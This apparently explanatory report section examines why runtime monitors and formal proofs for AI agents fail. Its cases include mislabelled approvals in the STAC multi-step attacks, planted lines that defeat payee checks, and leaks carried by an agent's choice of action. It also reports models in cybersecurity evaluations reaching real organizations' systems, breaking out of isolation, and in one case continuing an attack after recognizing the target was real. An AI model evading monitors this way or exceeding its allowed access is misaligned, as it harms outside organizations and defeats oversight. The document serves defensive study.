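It can also be hard to tell whether a run failed. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that the same request can have several acceptable answers, and that what counts as acceptable may depend on the context and the user. If the checker misses half of all failures, the bound for 3,000 runs with no detected failures doubles to 0.2%.

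### Incomplete policies and misleading labels

A monitor can enforce a policy perfectly and still allow harm that the policy doesn't prohibit. For example, Agent-C's rule for looking up orders accepts an email address as identification. Someone who knows a customer's email address can therefore get that customer's order details without breaking the rule.

Translating a written policy into formal rules can introduce other gaps. On one benchmark in Dantas and colleagues' review, language models translated descriptions into a formal planning language with the correct meaning in only 24.8% to 34.2% of cases. Palumbo and colleagues use a language model to translate policies, but say the translation has no formal guarantee. They check that every requirement has a rule and that every rule has a basis in the written policy.

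The labels on actions can be wrong too. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) applied five general rules to logs of earlier agent runs. One rule requires an approval before any irreversible action. The rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks on AgentDojo, but also 29.3% of runs without an attack. AgentDojo's logs contain no approvals, so the rules flagged every action of a risky type. In the banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of runs without an attack.

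The opposite error occurred in STAC, a collection of attacks in which each step but the last looks harmless. In one, the agent searches a database, reads from it, calls a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and then deletes data. The monitor recorded an approval because the tool's name contains "confirm", so it did not flag the deletion. But the agent had made that call itself, and the tool's name does not show that a person approved the deletion. An early version of the monitor also looked for "ack", short for "acknowledge", so it counted unrelated tools with "slack" in their names as approvals.

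An attacker may be able to influence the facts a rule relies on. Kekatos and colleagues tested rules that check where the agent got a payee or recipient. A single planted line defeated a simple version of this check in 94% to 99% of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. Linking the payee or recipient to the particular lookup that produced it stopped the attack without causing more false alarms.

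Labels on data can also miss information that an agent reveals through its choice of action. Suppose an agent sends "See you Monday" if a private medical result is positive and "See you Tuesday" otherwise. Both texts are public, but the choice between them reveals the result. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that the confidentiality guarantee of one existing information-flow system does not cover such leaks.

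If a label is uncertain, a monitor can use a probability instead. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) assigns probabilities to the basic facts and carries them through Datalog rules. Suppose a document has a 10% chance of containing an attack and a 20% chance of containing private data. The chance that it contains both is 2% if the two are independent, but can be as high as 10% if they are not. These results are reliable only if the initial probabilities are accurate.

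### Test environments that were not isolated

A proof about the harness can also fail because its description of the environment is wrong. In July 2026, two AI developers disclosed failures of this kind in evaluations of their models' hacking abilities. The models were supposed to work in environments isolated from real systems.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access. The environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that provided it. In six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed, models gained unauthorized access to real systems belonging to three organizations. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment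 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets.

Anthropic's description of the environment left out a connection that existed from the start, while OpenAI's models created a connection that the isolation was supposed to prevent. In both cases, a correct proof that no action in the described environment could affect an outside system would have reached a conclusion that was false in the real environment.

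Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but one of the three models continued its attack after recognizing that the target was real. This is the company's own account, which it published while arranging an outside review.

A test of 3,000 runs picked at random from the 141,006 would have had an 88% chance of missing all six. The rate of six in 141,006 does not apply to ordinary use, because the runs were hacking exercises and the models ran without some of the safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products.

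According to Anthropic, checking every route to the internet before the evaluations and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. A more cautious proof would allow for the environment being connected and require the harness to block all outside traffic in either case. Someone would still have to test the block from inside the environment, because the proof assumes the block works.
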